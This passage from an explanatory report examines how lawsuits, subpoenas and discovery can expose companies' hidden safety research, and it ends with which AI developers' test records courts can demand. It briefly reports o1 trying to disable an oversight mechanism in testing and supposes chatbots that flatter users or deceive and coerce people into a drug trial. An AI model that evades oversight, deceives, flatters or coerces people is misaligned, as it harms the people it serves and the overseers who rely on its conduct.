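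PFOA fits the California argument better because outsiders had little information about it. But DuPont withheld its placenta data from the EPA even though a disclosure law already applied, which is a good reason for independent checks.

The claim about avoidable lawsuits is more doubtful. Warnings on cigarette packs helped the companies in court by letting them argue that smokers knew the risks. Fuller disclosure might have protected the companies further, but it's uncertain how many people would have stopped smoking.

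Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Some people who commented on their draft still objected to the comparison, because AI developers publish safety reports and arrange outside testing. That is a real difference. The California report cites OpenAI's disclosure that its o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of cases in one test. Cigarette makers in the 1960s volunteered nothing comparable. But readers can't tell from a voluntary report what the developer left out.

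### Does embarrassment deter companies sooner than damages?

A manager who doesn't worry about damages in thirty years may still worry about seeing an email in the newspaper. *Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) argues that lawsuits deter misconduct partly by producing information. When bad news about a company breaks, customers and investors can't easily tell whether it was an isolated mistake. Discovery can show them what senior managers knew and when. In a summary of the 2020 book *Law and Reputation*, Shapira adds that the information must also spread widely, and people must believe it and see it as a sign of a deep flaw likely to cause trouble again.

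Damage to a company's reputation can come well before the largest payments. DuPont got bad press in 2003, fourteen years before its biggest settlement. If its managers in 1984 had expected such damage to cost another $100 million in 1984 dollars, the incinerator would have been worth buying at a 9 per cent chance of getting caught.

The DuPont study gives little support to this hope. Shapira and Zingales searched news articles from 1984 to 2015 for the executives named in the internal documents, and found that only the chief medical officer was mentioned in connection with PFOA. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, and the coverage didn't link the other ten to the pollution. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later became chairman of Bank of America, which praised his commitment to sustainability. These results suggest that the managers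 had little to fear, though a news search can't show what they privately worried about in 1984.

Reputation may be a weak deterrent for companies, even though they outlast their managers' careers and so might care about their names when their managers don't. Shapira and Zingales cite research showing that companies suffer little reputational damage when they harm outsiders, as polluters do, compared with when they cheat people they do business with. DuPont also moved its PFOA business into Chemours and referred reporters' questions there. Even harming customers doesn't always hurt sales. OxyContin's sales passed $2 billion the year after Purdue's first guilty plea. *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, which examined media coverage of well-known corporate cases, found that a judge's scolding doesn't necessarily damage a company's reputation.

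Delay weakens the threat of embarrassment for individual managers, much as it weakens the threat of damages. The threat is more serious when the lag is short. For example, Adam Mosseri was still running Instagram when he had to answer questions about a three-year-old chat in which his staff discussed what lawyers had cut from his slides.

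## Why does discovery usually need someone who has already been harmed?

Ruth Keller can sue the paint-stripper manufacturer because she already has liver disease. Suppose her neighbour Tom Brandt used the same product for years and feels well. The rat study would be more useful to him than to her, since he could still throw the stripper away and ask a doctor for liver tests. But he probably can't get it, because discovery happens only within a lawsuit, and a healthy person worried about a hazard usually has no grounds to sue.

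### Why a risk is rarely enough

Anyone who sues in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls with people abroad. An appeals court let them sue because interception was reasonably likely. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 5–4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

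The majority faulted the plaintiffs for lacking specific facts about whom the government was targeting, though only the government had those facts. Some plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, such as travelling to talk in person. The majority said they couldn't "manufacture standing" that way. Brandt's manufacturer would therefore argue that he can't create an injury by paying for a liver scan.

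A future harm can be enough for standing if the public evidence is good. The majority distinguished an earlier case in which farmers had standing to challenge the approval of genetically engineered alfalfa. Growers were already planting the engineered alfalfa in all the main seed-producing areas, and the bees that pollinate alfalfa have a range of at least two to ten miles.

The Court was stricter about damages in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged customers as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other suspects. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), 6,332 of them couldn't claim damages for these alerts because TransUnion hadn't sent the misleading information to anyone. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that a risk of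 future harm may still support a request for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. A lawsuit for an injunction can also include discovery, but Brandt would have to show that he faces imminent harm.

State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and some hear cases that federal courts would dismiss. Brandt would still need a legal claim, and the usual ones, negligence and product liability, generally require an injury. No general rule entitles a customer to see a manufacturer's research.

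If Brandt does fall ill, he may find no research to help him prove that the solvent caused his illness. Wagner (1997) reported in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce.

### Needing facts to get facts

In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court made discovery harder to reach by requiring a federal complaint to state a plausible claim. Earlier courts had often accepted a general description of the wrong. In *Twombly*, customers accused telephone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete. A brief supporting the customers pointed out that "only the defendant will know" whether it had conspired, but the Court held that the companies' similar behaviour wasn't enough to suggest an agreement.

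The justices worried about the cost of discovery in weak cases. Miller (2013), the law professor who had defended protective orders in 1991, calls such concerns speculative and overstated. The plausibility rule probably stops some baseless lawsuits, but a judge reading a complaint can't easily distinguish a plaintiff with no case from one whose evidence is in the company's files.

In the cases that succeeded, outsiders often supplied the missing facts. Leaks helped the states that sued the tobacco companies and the families who sued Meta. The IARC classification gave Roundup users scientific support for their claims. Regulatory filings helped too. The FDA posted data on heart attacks among Vioxx users years before most of the lawsuits, and Robert Bilott learned which chemical to ask about from a letter DuPont had sent to the EPA.

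Regulatory filings are a limited source because companies have to report only certain things. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, says that companies whose activities fall outside the reporting laws remain "essentially invisible to regulators and the public". Even a leaked copy of the rat study would only help Brandt describe the hazard, and he would still have no injury to sue over.

### Four kinds of future harm

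If a disease has a long latency, such as a cancer that appears 20 years after exposure, Brandt has no ordinary injury claim while he is healthy. When he becomes ill, he will struggle to prove the cause, partly because of scientific limits that no company created. Wagner cites a calculation that it would take six million rodents to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Proof is easier when a disease is rare and has one main cause, as with mesothelioma and asbestos.

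A diffuse harm may already affect many people, but each of them loses too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit or can't prove a personal loss. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users and millions of them make slightly worse decisions. A researcher might detect the effect across the group, but few users could show which of their own decisions it changed. A class action can combine small losses, but its members still need losses they can prove.

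A company's records of near misses can be among its most revealing. If a valve fails at the solvent plant and a worker closes it just before the vapour reaches a school, the company will probably investigate thoroughly. The parents can't sue for deaths that didn't happen, and under *TransUnion* the danger to their children won't by itself support damages in federal court. They could ask a court to order the company to replace the valves, but they would need evidence that another failure was imminent, and that evidence may be in the company's report.

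A catastrophe would injure many people who could sue, but too late for discovery to help prevent it. If an accident killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt almost any company, and Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Survivors might still obtain its records through the bankruptcy, as creditors did with Purdue's, unless the catastrophe was so severe that no court remained to order their release.

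### Routes that don't need an ordinary injury

Several kinds of legal action can reach a company's files before anyone falls ill.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Medical-monitoring claim | Healthy people exposed to a known hazard, in some states | Ordinary discovery about the hazard and the exposure |
| Public nuisance or consumer-protection suit | Mainly state attorneys general | Ordinary discovery, often on a large scale |
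| Investigative subpoena | Attorneys general and agencies | Documents and testimony before any lawsuit, usually kept confidential |
| Shareholder inspection | Shareholders with a proper purpose | Mostly board minutes and reports |
| Securities suit | Investors who lost money after a company misled them | Ordinary discovery, if the complaint survives |
| Texas Rule 202 | Someone investigating a possible claim | Testimony, and sometimes documents |
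| Contract or copyright suit | A party to the contract or the copyright owner | Safety records that happen to be relevant |

Brandt's best chance is a medical-monitoring claim, which would make the company pay for tests that could catch a disease early. West Virginia allowed such claims, which helped the people who had drunk DuPont's PFOA. Other states require a present injury. In 2005, for example, Michigan's highest court rejected a monitoring claim by people exposed to dioxin from a Dow Chemical plant. Even where such claims are allowed, Brandt would need some evidence that the solvent is dangerous and that a useful test exists. Medical monitoring fits toxic exposures well, but there is no medical test for the risk that an AI system will cause a disaster.

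Attorneys general can often sue over deception without showing that the deception made anyone ill. If the manufacturer advertised the stripper as "proven safe for home use", a state could seek its research to test that claim. If a company says little about safety, the state has fewer statements to challenge. Public nuisance, a legal claim for interfering with a right shared by the public, is less dependable. Oklahoma won a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids on this theory, but the state's Supreme Court overturned it in 2021. States can use their powers against AI developers too, and California has sued OpenAI.

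Investigative subpoenas come closest to solving the problem, because an agency can use them before it has a case. In *Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court said an agency could demand records even out of "official curiosity". *Discovery as Regulation*, by the law professor Diego Zambrano, describes a labour agency's demand for 160,000 pages about McDonald's restaurants. The company said producing them would cost more than $1 million and that its liability couldn't exceed $50,000, but the judge enforced the subpoena. But Brandt can only try to interest an agency in issuing one, and he may never learn what it finds.

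Shareholders need less evidence to inspect a company's records than to sue. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can inspect records if they have a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes, shareholders used this right to obtain company records, then sued over the board's failure to oversee aircraft safety. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right mainly to formal records such as board minutes. These records may show whether directors heard about a hazard, but they are unlikely to include a toxicologist's emails.

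Investors can sometimes sue before a product hurts anyone, because news of a danger can lower the share price. But a 1995 federal law requires unusually detailed complaints in securities fraud cases and generally pauses discovery while the judge considers a motion to dismiss. This makes it even harder for investors to get the internal documents they may need to write a sufficiently detailed complaint.

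Texas Rule 202 allows questioning under oath to investigate a possible claim before suing, which seems to suit Brandt. But in *In re DePinho* (2016), the Texas Supreme Court held that people can't use the rule to investigate a claim that isn't yet ripe, which excludes most worries about future harm.

Contract and copyright suits reach safety records only by accident. For example, the news publishers suing OpenAI obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations. Some of these might contain dangerous advice, but the publishers have no reason to look for it, and a protective order may stop them from telling anyone. The publishers would have trouble getting OpenAI's tests of whether a model could help make a weapon, because those have little to do with copyright.

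### Should lawsuits do a regulator's work?

Zambrano argues that in some areas Congress deliberately gave private plaintiffs an agency's job, so they need similar powers to investigate. For example, private plaintiffs bring 98 per cent of lawsuits under the main federal law against employment discrimination. He would judge the cost of discovery partly by comparing it with the cost of an agency investigation and counting benefits to people outside the case. Disney won a 2005 trial over a $140 million payment to a departing executive, but the records that came out led its board and other companies to change how they were run.

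This argument covers only part of the litigation over hazardous products. Zambrano says mass injury cases may have the same practical effects, but he doesn't claim the same justification for them, because they mostly rest on state law and Congress didn't choose those plaintiffs as enforcers. He also concedes that nobody can easily measure how much misconduct discovery deters.

Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make dangerous products safer when manufacturers conceal what regulators need to know. This doesn't contradict her earlier complaint that liability rewards ignorance, since lawsuits can expose existing research and also discourage new research. Luff (2015), in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, also argues that courts produced better technical information about tobacco than other institutions did. Tobacco is a favourable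 example for the argument that litigation is needed, because the FDA had no general authority over cigarettes until 2009.

*Regulation by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2008) sees "no public benefits" in imposing regulation through litigation. It objects that officials and private lawyers can use settlements to make rules that no legislature approved and that outsiders can hardly challenge. In 1998, for example, the EPA sued every maker of heavy-duty diesel engines in the US while the law barred it from changing the engine standards for several years. Settlements also bind only the companies that sign them, so new cigarette makers could undercut the ones that had settled with the states.

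Those are serious objections to settlements that set rules for a whole industry, but they don't apply to discovery itself. A court can make a company hand over its research without telling it how to run its business. Morriss and colleagues also say that ordinary rulemaking could achieve anything a settlement does, but this assumes the regulator knows there is a problem. The EPA didn't know that PFOA crossed the human placenta until a private lawyer sent it DuPont's files.

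The cost of lawsuits is a better objection. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average, and conclude that product liability is often not worth having, especially where market forces and regulation are strong. But a hidden hazard weakens both, because customers and regulators can't respond to a danger they don't know about.

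Better evidence might settle some of this. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) complains that people fill gaps in their knowledge of discovery with a few examples that "loom large in their imaginations". Tobacco and OxyContin are such examples, and they can't show how often discovery costs a great deal and reveals nothing important.

### Weil's proposal for AI disasters

Weil, a law professor, wants to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the developer took such a risk.

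In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into joining, and a few hundred suffer. They could sue for their own injuries. Weil would also charge the developer for worse outcomes that it should have known were possible when it released the system.

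His example is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the smaller disaster and, with eight billion people alive, 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million a life, a figure that Filan says US regulators use, the total is $81 billion. Almost all of that comes from the extinction estimate, which experts would dispute the most. The total is also about eight times the $10 billion that Weil says is usually the most insurance policies now cover, so many companies couldn't pay it.

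Weil would also make developers of especially dangerous systems strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, which is hard when experts don't know how to make the system safe. He would require liability insurance as well, which could give an outsider access to safety records before anyone is hurt, because a cautious insurer would probably want test results before selling a policy.

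The punitive damages would not help someone in Brandt's position get discovery, because an injured person would still have to sue. But if the damages depended on the risk of a much larger disaster, the developer's evaluation record (the prompts, outputs, scores, notes and reports from its tests of a model) would become relevant to the drug-trial case, and the injured person could get more in discovery. A developer also couldn't escape the damages by not testing, since a jury would ask what it should have known. It might still avoid writing down a frightening estimate of the risk that a plaintiff could show the jury.

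Weil thinks the rule could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody won such a case, as long as developers expected to be sued after a smaller accident. He admits to Filan that some kinds of disaster might come without a smaller accident first and would need other policies. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without making a large one less likely. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts this problem and says punitive damages should fall most heavily on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk, but a jury would find it hard to judge which accidents those are.

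American courts are unlikely to adopt the whole plan on their own. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil doubts they would make so large a change without legislation. He was still presenting the framework in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates advanced AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He told Filan that an advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know which precautions would make a system safe. That is a good argument against relying on detailed rules for building AI, but a weaker one against making developers give a regulator their test results, because officials could demand those without knowing how to fix the system.

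## Which of an AI developer's safety records can a court demand?

Suppose Tom Brandt asks a chatbot whether he can strip the paint off his bathtub with the window shut. It tells him he can, and the fumes leave him with brain damage. He sues the developer, and once the judge lets the case go ahead, his lawyer can ask for the company's files.

No special rule covers AI safety records, so a judge applies the same tests of relevance, proportionality and privilege as for a rat study. Trade secrecy and user privacy seldom keep a relevant record out of discovery entirely, but they affect how much of it the lawyers get and who may read it. The ratings below are rough judgements for a claim like Brandt's.

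| Record | Relevance | Burden | Privilege | Trade secrecy | User privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation record | High for tests of similar questions | Low once narrowed | Weak, unless lawyers ordered the tests | Moderate | Low |
| Red-team reports, by people who try to make the model misbehave | High if they cover dangerous advice | Low | As above | Moderate | Low |
| Training logs | Usually low | High | Rare | High | Varies |
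| Brandt's own chat log | Very high | Low | None | Low | Low |
| Other users' chat logs | Moderate | High | Rare | Low | High |
| Incident reports | High for similar injuries | Low | Often claimed, because lawyers get involved | Low | Moderate |
| Internal messages | High for what staff knew | Moderate | Decided message by message | Moderate | Low |
| Unpublished research | Depends on the subject | Low | Rare | High | Low |
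| Saved model versions | High if the parties dispute how the model behaved | High | None | Very high | Low |
| Outside evaluators' files | High | Low, but needs a subpoena | Weak, unless lawyers hired them | Moderate | Low |

Training records are a poor choice for Brandt to request because they rarely explain why a model gave a particular answer about fumes. They can also be so large that a judge limits discovery. Cen and colleagues report that the judge in a copyright case against Meta did so because the raw dataset was "massive compared to the datasets actually used".

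An outside evaluator's files are a more promising source. A confidentiality agreement with the developer doesn't defeat a subpoena, and the evaluator may have kept records the developer lost.

### Asking for the pre-release tests

Brandt's lawyer starts by requesting all documents about the model's safety. The developer objects that most of its tests concern hacking or weapons, that millions of test conversations would cost too much to review, and that the test questions are trade secrets. This last objection has some merit, because a test loses much of its value if later models can train on its questions.

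The developer may also say that its published safety report tells Brandt enough. Courts have disagreed about this kind of argument in criminal cases over TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused to order disclosure of the source code, partly because published articles described the method. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure. The founder of the company behind TrueAllele had written six of the seven studies that supposedly proved the program reliable. The defence could also point to a similar program, FST, whose code had been disclosed under an earlier court order. That code showed that FST left out some of the DNA data, which nobody could have learned from the program's documentation.

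*Pickett* is the better guide for Brandt. A safety report might give an overall score for medical and household advice without mentioning that the model did badly on questions about ventilation.

The two sides then narrow the request. Suppose they limit it to test conversations about household chemicals and fumes, from the released version and the last two candidates before it. That cuts three million conversations to 4,000. The developer will also search the messages of the five people who approved the release.

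Brandt's lawyer would be wise to ask first for a list of the tests, as Minnesota's lawyers asked for the tobacco companies' indexes, because a company may file its tests under a code name. The news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement say they first came across the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms. It turned out to be an internal project in which OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text and built a filter to block it.

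### Other people's conversations

Brandt's lawyer would also want to know whether the chatbot gave other people the same advice. In the closest precedent, the publishers suing OpenAI proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over all 20 million.

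OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and produce only those related to the publishers' work (OpenAI, 2025). The publishers estimated that such conversations made up between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, or about 200 to 1,200 of the sample. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). She reasoned that the unrelated conversations mattered too, because they showed what people used ChatGPT for, and OpenAI was relying on fair use, a copyright exception that permits some copying.

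According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang thought users had enough protection because the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the logs. OpenAI replied that removing names and contact details doesn't make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. This is a good point, since a detailed story can identify a person without a name. OpenAI also complained that Wang had refused to make the New York Times hand over its own chat logs.

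Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they gave their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found the orders "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". This standard of review is lenient, so another judge could still prefer a search like the one OpenAI proposed.

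The publishers won the order but didn't immediately get usable evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI had produced the logs with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable" and put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which means an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. OpenAI delivered a more readable version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

On 9 March 2026 Wang expanded what OpenAI had to produce. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her order to produce "the reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs" and to work out with the plaintiffs how to protect users' privacy. The publishers say OpenAI had gathered these conversations for Project Giraffe. A company's own tests can therefore reveal that it has already collected a large set of logs, which makes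 it harder for the company to argue that collecting them would be a burden.

The publishers also asked OpenAI to produce any similar evaluations it had run since the lawsuits began, or at least to list them in a privilege log. The court refused to order either, but left the publishers free to ask again.

The law professor Matthew Sag "absolutely" expects requests for logs in lawsuits over harmful chatbot answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. But Brandt has a weaker case than the publishers for obtaining a whole sample of logs. OpenAI's fair use defence made ordinary conversations relevant to the publishers' suit, but other users' conversations about recipes or homework are irrelevant to a claim about paint fumes. A judge would more likely have the developer search its logs for questions about solvents and remove identifying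 details from the results.

### Test results and messages that lawyers saw

OpenAI also withheld many internal documents as privileged. On 1 October 2025 Wang ordered it to produce most of the disputed documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The lawyer Phil Favro describes the ruling in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*.

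One document was a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's answers, much like an evaluation record. OpenAI said its employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house lawyers told staff to work together on copyright compliance. But the spreadsheet had no privilege label and no comments from a lawyer, only two entries suggesting that someone contact one. Wang treated it as an ordinary business document.

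OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel at its general counsel's direction for seeking and giving legal advice. Wang reviewed its messages one by one and found that several weren't privileged because they contained no legal advice. In another Slack exchange, about "model safety and training", employees considered ignoring the lawyers' advice. Most of that exchange wasn't privileged either, because the employees didn't say what the advice was. Wang let OpenAI withhold passages that repeated legal advice.

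Favro suggests that companies label privileged documents and add a sentence explaining their purpose. Developers who do this will make their privilege claims look stronger, but labeling a routine test doesn't make it legal advice. The ruling is also only a guide in Brandt's case, because his injury claim rests on state law and even a federal judge would normally apply that state's rules on attorney-client privilege.

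### Tests that lawyers order

A developer might try to keep its test results from being disclosed by having lawyers commission the tests. This works best once a lawsuit is likely, because the results can then be protected as work product. But most federal courts ask whether the company would have produced much the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit. A developer that tests every model before release probably would have, regardless of who commissioned the tests.

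A court can demand an outside expert's report even if a law firm hired the expert. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and it shared the report with regulators and about 50 employees. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce the report. An AI developer that hires its usual evaluators through a law firm could likewise be ordered to produce their reports.

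The protection is stronger when lawyers write the test questions themselves. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors' lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise their clients' books, and OpenAI wanted to see the attempts that hadn't helped their case. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* reports that the judge refused OpenAI's request because the prompts revealed how the lawyers were thinking. A developer could use the same argument against Brandt. But a company that constantly faces lawsuits could claim to be preparing for one whenever it tests a model, so the judge has to ask why each test took place.

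### Does claiming good faith give up the privilege?

A company can lose attorney-client privilege by using its lawyers' advice in its own defence. Authors suing OpenAI tried to show that it had lost the privilege this way after it deleted two collections of pirated books in 2022. OpenAI first said it had deleted the books because it no longer used them, then said its reasons were privileged.

In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege, partly by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. In her view, that denial put its "good faith and state of mind at issue", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege* (2025). Stein (2026), the judge above her, set her ruling aside on 6 February in *Opinion & Order* because OpenAI had only denied an accusation that the authors had to prove.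 OpenAI had promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was legal. But Stein agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to the advice about deleting the books.

Under Stein's rule, Brandt's developer could deny that it acted recklessly and still keep its lawyers' advice secret. But if an executive testified that the company believed the release was lawful because its lawyers had approved it, Brandt could ask to see that advice.

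### Why courts don't protect honest self-criticism

The developer may also argue that discovery discourages safety testing. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge accepted a similar argument and protected the minutes of meetings where doctors reviewed a patient's care. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege. Most courts have refused to extend it to companies' safety reviews.

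In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit held that even if a privilege for self-critical analysis existed, it wouldn't cover routine reviews from before an accident, because companies have good reasons to conduct them without it, including avoiding lawsuits, and rarely expect them to stay confidential.

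Judges are also reluctant to create new privileges because each one keeps evidence out of court. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create one for confidential reviews of professors' work, partly because Congress hadn't. Congress can be more selective, as it was in 2005 when it protected certain reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations but left ordinary medical records open to discovery.

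Pre-release tests of a chatbot look much like the reviews in *Dowling*. A developer has to test its product to find out whether it works, so the threat of discovery probably won't stop the testing. The argument for a privilege is stronger for research into remote risks that no customer or regulator has asked about, but a legislature could define that privilege more carefully than a judge.

### Private review and a restricted order

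Suppose Brandt's developer withholds 60 documents as privileged, and his lawyer challenges 25 of them. The judge can read these privately before ruling, as Wang did with a sample of OpenAI's messages about the deleted books. The developer must give Brandt's lawyer a spreadsheet of the model's answers about solvents, but it can withhold an email asking a company lawyer whether those answers could create liability. If a test report includes two paragraphs of legal advice, the developer must hand over the report but can black out those paragraphs.

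The judge then signs an order with terms such as these:

- Only Brandt's lawyers and two approved experts may read the test questions.
- They must read them on the developer's computers, but may take away copies of scores, reports and messages.
- If they file a document in court, the developer may ask to seal the test questions but not the results.
- They may report a continuing danger to a regulator.

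The developer would probably resist the last term. Without it, Brandt's lawyers could learn that the current model still gives the same advice but be unable to warn anyone.

Some findings are dangerous to disclose. A red-team report might include working instructions for a poison gas that testers got from the model. In Brandt's case, the judge can black out the instructions because they are irrelevant to his claim. But in a lawsuit over a chemical attack, they would be central evidence. The judge could keep them on a computer with no internet connection and let only vetted experts read them. The experts could then testify that the instructions worked, without repeating them.

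A neutral expert could also write a summary for the jury and check that it was fair to both sides. Under a 1980 law, judges in criminal cases already let prosecutors replace some classified documents with summaries. The recipe is dangerous enough to justify keeping it secret, but the public could still learn that testers had obtained it and when the company found out.

Restricted review can make evidence much harder to use. OpenAI let the publishers search its training data in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops it supplied. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They later lost programs and search results. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way they had used the system. In May 2026 OpenAI said the 78 million conversations had been available on the inspection system for more than a year, though it had spent months opposing their production.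 An order for Brandt's experts should therefore say which software they can use, who backs up their work and what each folder contains.

### The privatization of proof

Brandt may need information to justify asking for more, the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. They call a company's resulting control over the evidence the "privatization of proof", and they identify seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack:

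- the model
- its data
- documentation of how the company designed it
- logs of how people used it
- expertise
- computing power
- infrastructure, such as software for running tests

People discuss the last three less often, but Brandt would need them even if he won every dispute over documents. His lawyer can't interpret 4,000 test conversations without an expert, and the expert can't run a large model on an ordinary computer.

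Relevance also depends on the legal claim. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant wanted records from software that displayed applications to immigration officers. The court treated the software as an organisational tool and denied access to the records. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients complained that an algorithm had cut off their care, and the insurer said the algorithm only guided doctors. But UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that doctors would make the decisions, so the algorithm's real role was central to a claim for breach of contract.

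Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges decide how much access to order:

1. The judge asks whether the person could prove the claim with what they already have, or would fail even with everything the company has. If either is true, the request fails.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the company. The result must be at least as high as for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim.
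3. The company may offer a substitute that is just as useful for proving the point and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

The third step is the most practical, because it lets the two sides negotiate options between full access and none. The second step could produce strange results. Suppose the minimum for Brandt is permission to question the old chatbot. Cen and colleagues measure the benefit of access by what it would cost him to replicate it. If that is $500,000 and the risk to the developer is $5,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 100. If the test results are worth $2 million to him and put $200,000 at risk, their ratio is only 10. He would be denied the test results, even though they are worth ten times the risk, because the minimum was so safe to provide.

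He could answer that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer knew, so the minimum should include the test results. That seems right, but the outcome then depends on how the judge defines the minimum, which the formula doesn't settle.

### When the model has changed or gone

Brandt's chat log shows what the chatbot told him on one occasion. It doesn't show how often the model gave such advice, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An expert could ask the model Brandt's question 1,000 times. If three answers were dangerous, and a million people had asked something similar, about 3,000 of them would have received dangerous advice. The expert could also test whether a simple warning in the model's instructions would have prevented those answers.

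To test the chatbot, Brandt would need the version he used, along with its hidden instructions, safety filters and settings. Rule 34 allows a party to test things as well as read them, but the developer may have replaced the model months ago. Today's chatbot might answer correctly because the company fixed the fault after his accident. At trial, the rules of evidence would generally stop him from using that fix to prove negligence, though he could still ask about it in discovery.

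Changes to ChatGPT can affect what its logs reveal. The 88 million conversations that Wang ordered in March came from before OpenAI added its filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law. Later logs could make such repetition look rarer than it had been. But the publishers say the older conversations include none in which ChatGPT looked up articles online to answer a question, so they can't be used to show how that later feature behaved.

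A developer may say it has retired the old model and can't run it without great expense. Cen and colleagues would let it offer a substitute, such as a search of the training data. That could help a publisher show that a model had copied its articles, but Brandt couldn't use it to find out how often the chatbot recommended closing the window. He might learn that from the old evaluation record if the testers had asked similar questions. Otherwise he needs the model itself, so his lawyer should ask the developer, in the first letter, to preserve that exact version and the settings it ran under.

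## What have lawsuits and state investigations drawn out of AI developers so far?

Tom Brandt's lawsuit is invented, but OpenAI faces real ones over a teenager's suicide, a school shooting and a cyberattack by its own AI agents. It has also been through a trial about its corporate structure. News coverage of these cases tends to mix four kinds of information:

- allegations, which a plaintiff can make before seeing any internal record
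- records that OpenAI has produced to an opponent but the public can't read
- public evidence, such as testimony in open court
- facts that OpenAI had already published, which nobody needed a lawsuit to learn

### Musk's lawsuit and the firing of Sam Altman

The most detailed testimony about safety reviews at OpenAI came from a lawsuit over whether it could become a for-profit business. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued the company, chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Altman responded that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

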